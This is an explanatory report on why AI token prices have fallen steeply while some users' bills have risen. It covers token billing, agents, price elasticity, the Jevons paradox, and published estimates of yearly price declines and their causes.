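# Falling AI prices and the growth of heavy AI use

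## How AI use is measured and charged for

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text in small units called tokens, and the companies that sell access to them charge customers by the number of tokens they use. Since 2023 the price of any given level of ability has dropped steeply, but many users' spending has risen, a pattern that Fortune (2026) called "cheaper tokens, bigger bills".

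*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard AI tests fell roughly five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Even at the slow end of that range, a job that costs $100 today would cost $4 in two years. Yet some users still run up large bills. In August 2026, the technology news site TNW (2026) published the costs that some 350 Microsoft employees reported for their own AI use over 28 days. The median was about $300 and the highest was $28,000. By comparison, a seat for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, costs $30 a month. Because the employees supplied the figures themselves, the median may not hold for Microsoft as a whole.

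Much of the puzzle arises because people use the word "price" for several different things. Knowing what appears on a bill helps to separate them.

### Tokens and what they cost

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a long research paper perhaps 125,000. The exact count depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so token counts from different models are only loosely comparable. Anthropic changed its tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7, and the software developer Simon Willison estimated that the change made Opus 4.7 about 1.4 times as expensive as the model before it (Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*).

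What the customer buys with these tokens is inference: running a trained model to produce an answer, as opposed to training it in the first place. Sellers meter several kinds of token. Input is everything the customer sends, including instructions and documents. Output is what the model writes back. Many current models also write reasoning tokens, working notes that come before the visible answer and that the customer may never see. Cached input is text that the model has already processed for an earlier request and can reuse. OpenAI gives the token charge as a plain sum:

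token charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached-input rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

Reasoning has no separate term here because it counts as output. Most sellers quote the rates per million tokens. The table shows some rates from late 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and general price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and Willison's (2026) running weblog notes on model prices.

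| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), from December 1 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI), shorter prompts | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Output costs five times as much as input in every row, and cached input costs between a fortieth and a tenth as much. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, attribute this ordering to the computing work each kind of token requires. A model can process a whole prompt in a single pass but has to write its answer one token at a time, which uses the machines for longer. Cached input avoids most of the work because the seller has stored the results of the earlier pass and only has to fetch them.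 Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to store text for five minutes and twice the normal rate to store it for an hour. The five-minute option saves money if the text is reused even once in that time.

The visible answer can be a small part of what the customer pays for. Willison reproduces the cost of running one large set of tests on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which came to $2,407. The answers cost $313, reasoning $815, cache writes $897, cache reads $264 and fresh input $118.

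### What an agent does differently

A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent works toward a goal in many steps. At each step, the model calls a tool (to open a file, run tests or search for a phrase, for example), a program carries out the call, and the result is added to the record that the model processes before choosing the next step. All of this is billable. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Willison, 2026) reports an estimate by Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code, that a day's work with it equalled about 4,400 typical chatbot queries, or $15 to $20 of tokens. *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a much more extreme case from May 2026, in which Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, and two others kept roughly 100 coding agents running for 30 days. The agents made 7.6 million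 requests and used 603 billion tokens, and OpenAI covered the cost. That is about 79,000 tokens per request, the length of a short novel, and almost none of it can have been new text typed by a person.

This rereading makes the cached rate important. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens used by a coding agent at low reasoning effort, and their cost at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Cached input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

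Multiplying a raw token count by a single rate can give a badly wrong estimate of what the usage cost. InfoQ's *月烧 1.5 万亿 token，年烧 1.32 亿美元？* (2026), a Chinese news article, examines one such estimate for an engineer whose public profile showed 1.5 trillion tokens in a month. An onlooker assumed a rate of $8 per million tokens and got about $11 million. The article also includes a usage record for Opus 5.5 in which 73.3 billion tokens cost about $30,000, or $0.41 per million, roughly a tenth of that model's ordinary input rate. At that average, the engineer's month would cost about $615,000, roughly one-eighteenth of the onlooker's figure, though this is also a guess.

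### Four meanings of "price"

The **list price** is the published price per million tokens for using a model through its API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. It is the easiest figure to find and the one people quote most often. GPT-4 cost $30 for input and $60 for output when OpenAI released it in 2023, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14 in early 2026 (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, 2026). But list prices can also rise from one model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had twice the list price of GPT-5.4, according to Willison, and the top two models in the table above both cost more per token than GPT-5.2 did.

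The **price at fixed ability** is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given test score at a given date. It is tracked by finding the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, say on a set of hard science questions, this year and then the cheapest that reaches it next year. These will usually be different models. Gundlach and colleagues report that this price falls five- to tenfold a year. They multiply the number of tokens each model used on a test by that model's token prices, so heavy token use can offset a low price per token. Customers get the saving only by moving to the newer, cheaper model and asking no more of it than before. Those who always want a frontier model (one of the most capable on sale) do not get it. In the same data, the cost of running frontier models through the tests rose between three- and eighteenfold a year.

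The **cost per task** is the total price of the tokens used to complete a task, including those used in failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time at $2 per attempt costs $4 per completed task on average. Budgets reflect this cost, which can rise even while the list price of tokens falls.

A model with a lower list price can cost more to use. Chen and colleagues gave two models the same competition problem about a lottery, and both got the right answer. GPT-5.2, priced at $14 per million output tokens, used 1,023 tokens, including reasoning, which cost about 1.4 cents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was priced at $3 per million but used 12,335 tokens, nearly all of them for reasoning, so its answer cost about 3.7 cents, more than twice as much.

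Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared their total costs in pairs. In 55 of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. When they excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, 70% of these reversals disappeared. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a higher count, roughly one in three of 336 comparisons. Chen and colleagues' totals include wrong answers, so a buyer would also need each model's failure rate to estimate the cost per finished job. Costs are also hard to predict, because the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when Chen and colleagues sent the same question to the same model several times.

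A task can also cost more when a seller replaces a model with a new one whose token prices are the same or lower. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 kept the input and output prices of Fable 5 and cut the price of cached input by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that its average test task cost $3.76 on Fable 5.1, compared with $3.14 on Fable 5, with both at their highest effort setting. The newer model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the price cut, the task would have cost about $5.16.

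Effort settings, which tell a model how much reasoning to do, complicate the comparison. On Fable 5.1, the highest setting used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest. One step below the highest, the model cost $2.72 per task, less than Fable 5 at full effort, and scored 65 instead of 66. Buyers therefore chose part of the increase, though not always consciously. *The Price of Thinking* documents, for example, that developers who left the relevant settings blank on Claude Sonnet 5 got high effort by default.

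The **seller's own cost** is what the company spends on chips, electricity and other inputs to produce the tokens. Price lists do not show it, so outsiders have to infer it. One approach starts from open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many firms can offer the same open-weight model, so competition should push its price down towards the cost of the computing. For that reason, Gundlach and colleagues use these prices as a rough guide to technical progress. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores. The difference cannot all be assumed to be profit, because closed models may cost more to run. Buyers also evidently value something in closed models that the tests miss, since open models' share of use stayed below 30% on the marketplace Demirer and colleagues studied, despite the discount.

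### Three ways of paying

Under metered billing, customers pay more as they use more tokens. Developers who build on an API usually pay this way, at list price with some adjustments. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait and double for faster responses from Opus 5.5. Web searches cost an extra $10 per thousand.

Individuals mostly buy flat-rate plans, which have a fixed monthly fee and usage limits rather than per-token charges. Claude's paid plans have weekly limits, and most also have limits for each five-hour window. Anthropic tells subscribers that how quickly they reach a limit depends on the model, the length of their chats and the size of their files, so token use still matters even though the plan doesn't charge for it directly. Subscribers who reach a limit can buy usage credits to continue, and this extra use is metered. Agents strain flat-rate plans the most, because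 one request can start a lot of work. In spring 2026, GitHub responded with token-based limits per session and per week for Copilot, its coding assistant (Willison, 2026).

Large companies increasingly pay a small fixed fee for each employee, or seat, plus a charge for every token used. Anthropic's Enterprise plan used to include enough use for a typical workday. According to Willison, it now costs $20 a month per seat, plus usage at API prices, and many customers learned of the change only at renewal. OpenAI moved business users of Codex, its coding agent, to token-based rates in April 2026.

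The choice of plan can affect the bill more than any of the rates. In May 2026 Willison, who claims to be only a "moderately heavy" user, ran a tool that estimates what a month of coding with agents would have cost at API prices. It estimated $1,199.79 for Claude Code and $980.37 for Codex. Willison's two subscriptions cost $100 each. On Anthropic's Enterprise terms, the Claude usage alone would have cost about $1,220. The usage figures are estimates at list price and do not show what it cost Anthropic or OpenAI to serve the requests. They also assume that someone paying by usage would have worked the same way, which is doubtful because many people would have run fewer agents at $1,220 a month.

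## Why a lower price can raise total spending

When the price of a token falls, people use more tokens, but total spending rises only if the extra use outweighs the discount. Economists measure this response with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. A price cut raises spending if elasticity is above one and lowers it if elasticity is below one. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency networks that do useful computing as part of their mining, states this rule as a lemma. Its claim that demand for AI inference has an elasticity above one is an expectation, not a measurement.

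### The arithmetic of elasticity

Suppose elasticity has the same value, e, at every price. Then

use = k × price^(−e)

spending = price × use = k × price^(1−e)

where k is a constant that reflects the size of the market. If the price falls tenfold, use grows by a factor of 10^e and spending changes by a factor of 10^(e−1).

| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
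|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

A customer who used to spend $100 a month would now spend about $32, $100 or $316. When prices fall this far, small differences in elasticity lead to large differences in spending.

The "one percent" in the definition works only for small changes. If the price falls by 50%, use has to rise by 100% to keep spending unchanged, and if it falls by 90%, use has to rise by 900%. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026), which models AI's effect on energy use, gives the general formula. If efficiency removes a fraction η of the resource needed per task, demand has to grow by η/(1 − η) to cancel the whole saving.

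### Where elasticity comes from

In a simple model, people give a task to an AI when the task's value divided by the number of tokens it needs is higher than the price per token. At $10 per million tokens, they hand over only the tasks worth more than $10 per million tokens. If the price drops to $5, they add the tasks worth between $5 and $10. Elasticity therefore depends on how many tasks are worth slightly less than the current price, compared with the number worth more.

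Now suppose the values have what statisticians call a Pareto tail. In words, a few tasks are worth a great deal per token, many more are worth a little, and each time the price halves, the number of tasks worth doing grows by the same factor. The upper end of the income distribution has roughly this shape. As a formula:

number of tasks worth more than the price = C × price^(−a)

This is the same equation as the one for use, with a in place of e. If every task needs the same number of tokens, the elasticity of demand is a. Suppose 1,000 tasks are worth doing at $10 per million tokens. At $1, about 3,200 would be worth doing if a is 0.5, and about 32,000 if a is 1.5.

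The model also says something about whether a larger bill is a bad sign. When a is 1.5, the average task that people hand over is worth three times what it costs, whatever the price happens to be. Someone whose bill has tripled is getting three times as much value as before. (This assumes that people know what their tasks are worth, which is generous.)

The Pareto tail is an assumption, and it can't hold at very low prices because the number of tasks worth doing is limited. Once the price is below the value of nearly all of them, further cuts add little use and mostly reduce total spending.

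### Four ways to use more

The threshold model assumes that each task uses a fixed number of tokens from one kind of model, but real buyers have more choices. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) discusses companies that use AI to check, score and rank things, and this work illustrates most of those choices.

When the price of AI falls, a firm can expand an existing use. If it had an AI check 10% of its transactions, it might now have it check all of them. The firm can also add new uses, such as checking work in progress when it previously reviewed only the finished product. It can also use more computation on each task, for example by assessing a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, or by having one model check another's assessment.

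The remaining option, moving to a better model, differs because it raises the average price paid per token and may not change the number of tokens. At the late-2026 list prices given earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for both fresh input and output. A firm that moved a tenth of its tokens from Luna to Astra would see its bill rise almost ninefold with no change in its token count.

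Extra computation can also substitute for a better model, and vice versa. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small model with a long chain of reasoning can sometimes match a large model that answers straight away. A buyer who switches to the large model may therefore use fewer tokens and still pay more.

### Better models at the same price

All four are responses to a lower price. Spending can also rise because the models have improved, even if the price hasn't changed, and it's easy to confuse the two causes.

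In the threshold model, if an improvement makes every task worth ten times as much per token, people hand over exactly as many new tasks as they would after a tenfold price cut, but the price per token stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price cut reduces spending to about a third of its old level, while the improvement raises it to about three times its old level.

In practice, price cuts and model improvements arrive together. If elasticity is 0.8, a price cut alone won't raise spending. But if the price falls tenfold and the value of tasks also rises by a factor of 1.8, spending rises slightly. So falling prices and rising bills together don't show that elasticity is above one. Showing that requires price changes that did not coincide with model improvements. Finding such changes is the difficulty with the market estimates discussed later.

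### Jevons and coal

The idea that efficiency can raise consumption goes back to *The Coal Question*, which the English economist William Stanley Jevons published in 1865. Jevons worried that Britain would run short of cheap coal. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* contrasts his worry with a more hopeful view, that coal could do many times more useful work while the amount burned stayed level or fell. Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption, and argued that it led to higher consumption instead.

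Jevons's book explains the mechanism with the example of a blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, the iron trade becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the larger number of furnaces burns more coal than the old ones did. As evidence, Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third, and that their total coal consumption then rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

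Those figures imply that iron output grew about thirtyfold or more. Cheaper fuel can hardly explain all of that growth, because Britain was also building its railways in those decades and needed iron for them at almost any price. Jevons's own example therefore mixes a response to efficiency with a shift in demand, as the AI figures do. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that John Maynard Keynes later called the argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated".

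Economists call the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels the "rebound". At 0%, the whole saving remains. Above 100%, total consumption rises, which economists call "backfire" and most other people call the Jevons paradox. For a small efficiency gain that buyers receive in full, the direct rebound roughly equals the elasticity, so a rebound of 50% means an elasticity of about 0.5.

Many rebounds are well short of backfire. Households with efficient lighting leave it on longer, but this cancels only about 5 to 12% of the expected saving. Estimates for whole economies are higher because they include indirect effects, such as people spending the money they save on other things that use energy. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a simulation in which every sector became 5% more energy-efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% in the short run (a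 30% rebound) and by 2.5% in the long run (a 50% rebound). A similar simulation for Spain found a long-run rebound of 87%. The results of both simulations depend on what the modellers assumed about how easily firms and households can change what they buy.

Computing looks closer to the point where extra use cancels out the savings from efficiency. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amount of computation in the world's data centers grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. People often cite this as a success for efficiency, since electricity use would otherwise have grown far more. If the efficiency gains had caused all of the growth in computation, the rebound would have been about 107%. Some of the growth would surely have happened anyway, as more people came online,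 so the true rebound was probably lower, though we can't tell how much lower from these two totals.

Direct estimates for cloud computing are also inconclusive. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for 2013 and a more recent one of about 0.5. For AI itself, *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports that Meta's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the company kept finding new uses. But this example covers only one company, during a period when AI was also getting much better.

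### Does reasoning have a saturation point?

A rebound requires both an efficiency gain and elastic demand. Wiesner and colleagues think past experience with computing is a poor guide to the future. They say demand for earlier kinds of computing eventually levelled off because markets matured and human attention ran out. Reasoning models, they say, have no such limit, because more computation keeps producing better answers through longer chains of thought, wider searches and more self-correction. Even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, they expect developers and users to spend the gains on deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

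This argument has a gap, because an answer may keep improving with more tokens without improving enough for anyone to pay for them. Whether a lower price raises total spending depends on how quickly the benefit grows with more tokens. On a single task, a sensible buyer keeps adding tokens until the next one is worth no more than its price.

If each doubling of the tokens used on a task adds the same dollar amount of benefit, the total benefit is b × ln(tokens), where b is a constant. The next token is worth b/tokens, and the buyer stops when that equals the price, at b/price tokens. Spending on the task is therefore b at any price, even though demand never saturates. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the buyer uses ten times as many and pays the same total.

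When tokens get cheaper, spending on a task rises only if each doubling of the tokens used is worth more than the one before. That might be true when extra reasoning determines whether a model finds a proof. In many everyday tasks, each doubling is worth less. If doubling the tokens halves the chance of an error, the elasticity is 0.5, and spending falls as tokens get cheaper. The last step up in effort on Claude Fable 5.1, for example, added about a dollar to the cost of an average test task and one point to the score.

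Wiesner and colleagues write that performance scales with exponential investments in computation. Read literally, this means each doubling of computation brings a roughly equal gain, which is the case where spending per task stays flat as the price falls. Total spending could still rise, because more people will want a task done when the same money buys a better result. But that rise would come from growth in the number of tasks, which can stop once demand is met.

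### Redesigning systems around cheap tokens

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) develops the same idea in more detail. It models companies that build products on top of other firms' AI models. Each company chooses how many reasoning steps, how much memory and how many tools its system uses. Added complexity makes the system more productive, with diminishing returns, but uses more tokens. When tokens are expensive, the best design is a single plain request. As they get cheaper, companies switch to agents that may take hundreds of steps to answer one query. Zhang and Zhang call the result a "structural Jevons paradox" because it comes from redesigned systems and not just from more customers.

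Their elasticity has two parts:

total elasticity = response of output + (share of tokens due to added complexity × response of complexity)

Total spending rises only if a 1% price cut raises token use by more than 1%. Suppose the cut raises a company's output by 0.4%. If the company already runs an agent that uses ten times the tokens of a plain request, 90% of its tokens come from added complexity, and complexity has to rise by more than about 0.67% for spending to rise. If its system uses only 1.25 times the tokens of a plain request, 20% of its tokens come from added complexity, and complexity has to rise by more than 3%. On these numbers, a price cut can raise spending much more easily at companies that already use agents heavily than at those just starting.

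Zhang and Zhang then simulated a market in which the price of tokens suddenly halved. Reasoning depth rose by 45%, memory by 38% and the use of tools by 25%, and the elasticity was 1.42. At that elasticity, halving the price raises token use about 2.7-fold and spending by about a third. They present this as confirmation of the paradox, but the simulation is a check on their algebra, because the simulated companies follow the model's equations. A different assumption about the value of complexity would have given a different elasticity.

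In a later version of the paper, Zhang and Zhang partly tested this mechanism using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. They checked whether models with lower prices received requests with more tokens. Depending on the method, the estimates ranged from slightly more tokens at lower prices to slightly fewer. Tokens per request among coding agents nearly tripled between March and October 2026, but people also send their most complex work to the most capable models, so the effect of price is hard to isolate. In the rest of that version, Zhang and Zhang set the effect of price on tokens per request to zero. Companies have redesigned their systems to use more tokens, but it is still unclear whether they did so because tokens got cheaper or because agents started to work.

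### When the rebound fails

Hill treats the Jevons effect as a conditional hypothesis and lists reasons cheaper AI might not lead to much more use. An organization may have little latent demand, meaning work it would like done but can't afford. The extra work may have little value. Laws or professional rules may limit automation, or people may not trust the results. The AI may also cost little compared with preparing the evidence, connecting it to other systems and reviewing the output.

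Latent demand varies a lot by trade. An accounting firm has a fixed number of clients who each file one tax return a year, and cheaper tokens won't change that. A software company usually has a long list of features and bugs that nobody has had time for. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* models this by scaling each sector's rebound to how strongly that sector's customers respond to lower prices. It assumes rebounds of 30 to 100% depending on the task, so backfire is at the edge of its range.

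Extra work can also add less value than its quantity suggests. Hill cites a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading AI models judged the same material. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so their combined verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. A company that paid for all nine would have gained little from the last seven.

Human review may be the most important limit on this effect. Suppose a task needs $1 of tokens and $9 of an employee's time to check the result. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the full cost of the task falls only 9%, from $10 to $9.10. Even if demand for the finished task is quite elastic, at 1.5, the number of tasks rises by only about 15%, so spending on tokens falls by almost 90%. If the task needed no checking, the same price cut and elasticity would more than triple spending on tokens.

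This means that the elasticity of demand for tokens depends on how much of the job the tokens pay for. It should be higher where software can check the work automatically, by running tests on code for instance, and lower in medicine or law, where a qualified person has to sign off. It could also change over time. If AI takes over the checking as well, the $9 turns into more tokens, and a cheap task with expensive supervision becomes one where the price of tokens matters a great deal. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, make a related point about companies that assemble their work from many specialized agents: the arrangement pays only if the cost of checking each task grows more slowly than the number of agents involved. (They founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, so they have an interest in it working.)

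### What people think AI ought to cost

So far the buyer has compared the price of a token with the value of the task. But people often judge a price against what they expect to pay, which economists call a reference price. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine lying on a hot beach while a friend went to buy them a beer. The median price they would pay was $2.65 for a beer from a fancy hotel and $1.50 for the same beer from a run-down grocery store, even though they would drink it on the beach either way.

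An arbitrary first price can set the general level of what people will pay, even when they value goods consistently relative to one another. For *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would buy various goods at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered considerably more, but they still ranked the goods sensibly, offering more for a better bottle of wine than for an ordinary one.

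This suggests that someone who first encountered AI as a $20 monthly subscription might consider $200 outrageous, even if the tool saved working time worth several times that amount. In the threshold model, the reference price would act as an extra barrier, keeping out tasks worth more than they cost. If the reference price later rose, spending would rise without any change in actual prices or AI models.

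It is most likely to move if people change what they compare AI with. Willison's coding agents would have cost roughly $1,200 a month at list price, which is 40 times the price of a seat for Microsoft 365 Copilot but modest compared with wages. For an employee who costs the company $10,000 a month, it comes to 12%, or just under five hours of a 40-hour week. An agent that saves more time than that pays for itself, provided the employee does something useful with the hours. That condition is easy to forget, and comparing AI with wages can justify wasteful spending as easily as comparing it with software can block sensible spending.

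Habit might add to the effect. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled goods for which past use makes present use more valuable, and showed that demand for them responds more to a lasting price change in the long run than in the short run. The same seems plausible for AI agents, since people learn what to delegate to them and rearrange their work around them. If so, a study of only the first few weeks after a price cut will underestimate the long-run response.

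No one has tested how well these findings apply to AI. Thaler's subjects imagined buying a beer, and the students bid their own money on small consumer goods. Much of the heavy spending on AI comes from companies, where the person running the agents often isn't the one who pays and a finance department may insist on comparing costs with results. A reference price could matter less there, or last year's software budget could serve as the reference instead.

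## How fast AI prices have fallen

Published estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of the spread arises because researchers used different tests, years and definitions of price.

### Price per token at a fixed score

A simple way to measure the fall is to pick a test score and follow the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches it. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When GPT-3 opened to the public in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B reached that score for $0.06, a thousandfold drop, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83%, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or roughly twelvefold a year.

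Appenzeller was writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but acknowledged weaknesses in the analysis. A model trained on the test questions can match a more expensive model's score without matching its ability, which would exaggerate the fall in prices. On the other hand, Appenzeller searched only OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models and may have missed cheaper ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used the same approach on six tests in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). Prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. One of the results, a 40-fold yearly fall, is for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. These are the models behind it, with input and output combined into a single price:

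| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The 40-fold rate is the slope of a smooth trend fitted to these prices, so it doesn't show that nearly the whole drop came in the 14 months to May 2024. Over the next seven months, the price changed by only one cent. Buyers were getting a much better model for the money, since Phi 4 scored 53% against GPT-4's 33%, but anyone content with GPT-4's score saved almost nothing more. GPT-4's score was only eight percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, because the questions have four options.

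The 900-fold figure needs even more caution because it extrapolates from four models released over seven months. In that time, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions fell about 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, the steepest trend in the data. At that pace, the price would have fallen about 900-fold in a full year, to less than one cent, but it did not fall that far during the period studied. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. The slowest trend, about ninefold a year, covers 18 months and is for the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a set of short programming exercises.

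### Price of a whole test

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs, so Gundlach and colleagues priced whole tests instead. They used the lowest token prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages, and fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost among models with the same score. The score enters as log-odds, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. The main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would have no reason to choose it.

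| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Competition mathematics (mock AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.68 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The software-engineering estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 13 data points. The data fit anything from prices rising by almost half each year to prices falling 32-fold. This uncertainty matters because fixing bugs in real software is the test closest to what coding agents do.

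Gundlach and colleagues also sorted models into bands by their score on the science questions. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. They suggest that makers of more capable models may have had more room to use techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a new score is often inefficient and expensive, so the price of that score can fall a long way, while models with low scores were already cheap when the data began. In either case, buyers save most from waiting a year when the capability they want is new.

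They give three reasons for finding a slower fall than Epoch AI did. Their costs include the extra tokens that newer models use, especially reasoning models. Their data begin in April 2024, so they exclude the first years of the market, when prices may have dropped unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per test as Epoch AI.

The number of models is probably the most important reason for the gap with the highest figures, because a single low-priced model like Phi 4 can greatly change the slope of a trend line with only four models. The later start can't explain the gap, since the 900-fold trend ran from May to December 2024, within the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. The extra tokens seem to have mattered less then. The blog Simian Words quotes a check from Epoch AI's method notes in which the cost of whole tests fell about as fast as the price per token. The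 largest difference was 200-fold a year against 400-fold.

The cost of completing a whole task has fallen faster for some hard coding tasks. On one set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, where models write code and revise it after seeing the results, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which compounds to a 64-fold fall a year. Other reasonable ways of drawing the trend line give halving times from 2.4 down to 1.7 months, or falls of 33-fold to nearly 150-fold a year.

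Epoch AI had lowered its estimate by early 2026. Its article *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the decline at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year and notes in a footnote that Epoch AI's earlier study isn't ideal evidence, partly because it left out reasoning models. The article's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

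The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. Someone comparing only the two price lists would have wrongly concluded that the work was getting more expensive.

The best-supported estimate for science and mathematics is that prices have fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2024. This may still overstate the savings on real work. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on tests and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. A company that replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one that has the same score may therefore see more failures.

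### Where the savings came from

Several things can lower the price of an answer. Appenzeller lists better chips, software that moves less data in and out of memory, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 improves performance at least fourfold. Models have also shrunk. By 2024, a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could outperform one with 175 billion from three years earlier, largely because developers had learned to train small models on far more text. Open-weight models also let many firms sell the same product, which cuts profit margins.

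How long prices keep falling depends partly on whether the decline so far came mostly from shrinking margins or from technical progress. Margins can shrink only until they are gone, while technical progress may continue for much longer.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by using open-weight prices as their guide to technical progress and attributing any faster fall among models in general to competition. They then divided the open-model trend by the improvement in hardware, using an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing fell 30% a year. What remained they called algorithmic progress. Their published rates give the following yearly factors, which multiply to the total:

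| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The algorithmic factor is about three on both tests. Competition accounts for most of the difference between the tests, but the intervals around these estimates are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

"Algorithms" here means everything other than chips and margins, including better training data and smaller models. The estimated threefold yearly gain also depends on looking only at the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of the science test fell just 1.2-fold a year, which is less than better chips alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or abilities the test doesn't measure.

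An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues controlled for hardware differently, by using mid-2025 prices for both old and new models. All the models therefore ran on the same generation of machines, so better chips could not affect the trend. Restricting the data to open models again removed most of the effect of competition. Prices fell three- to fourfold a year by one method and about twelvefold by another, which the researchers summarized as three- to tenfold.

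They also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. This helps agents, which read far more text than they write, more than it helps reasoning models, which write a lot.

#### Did better chips contribute?

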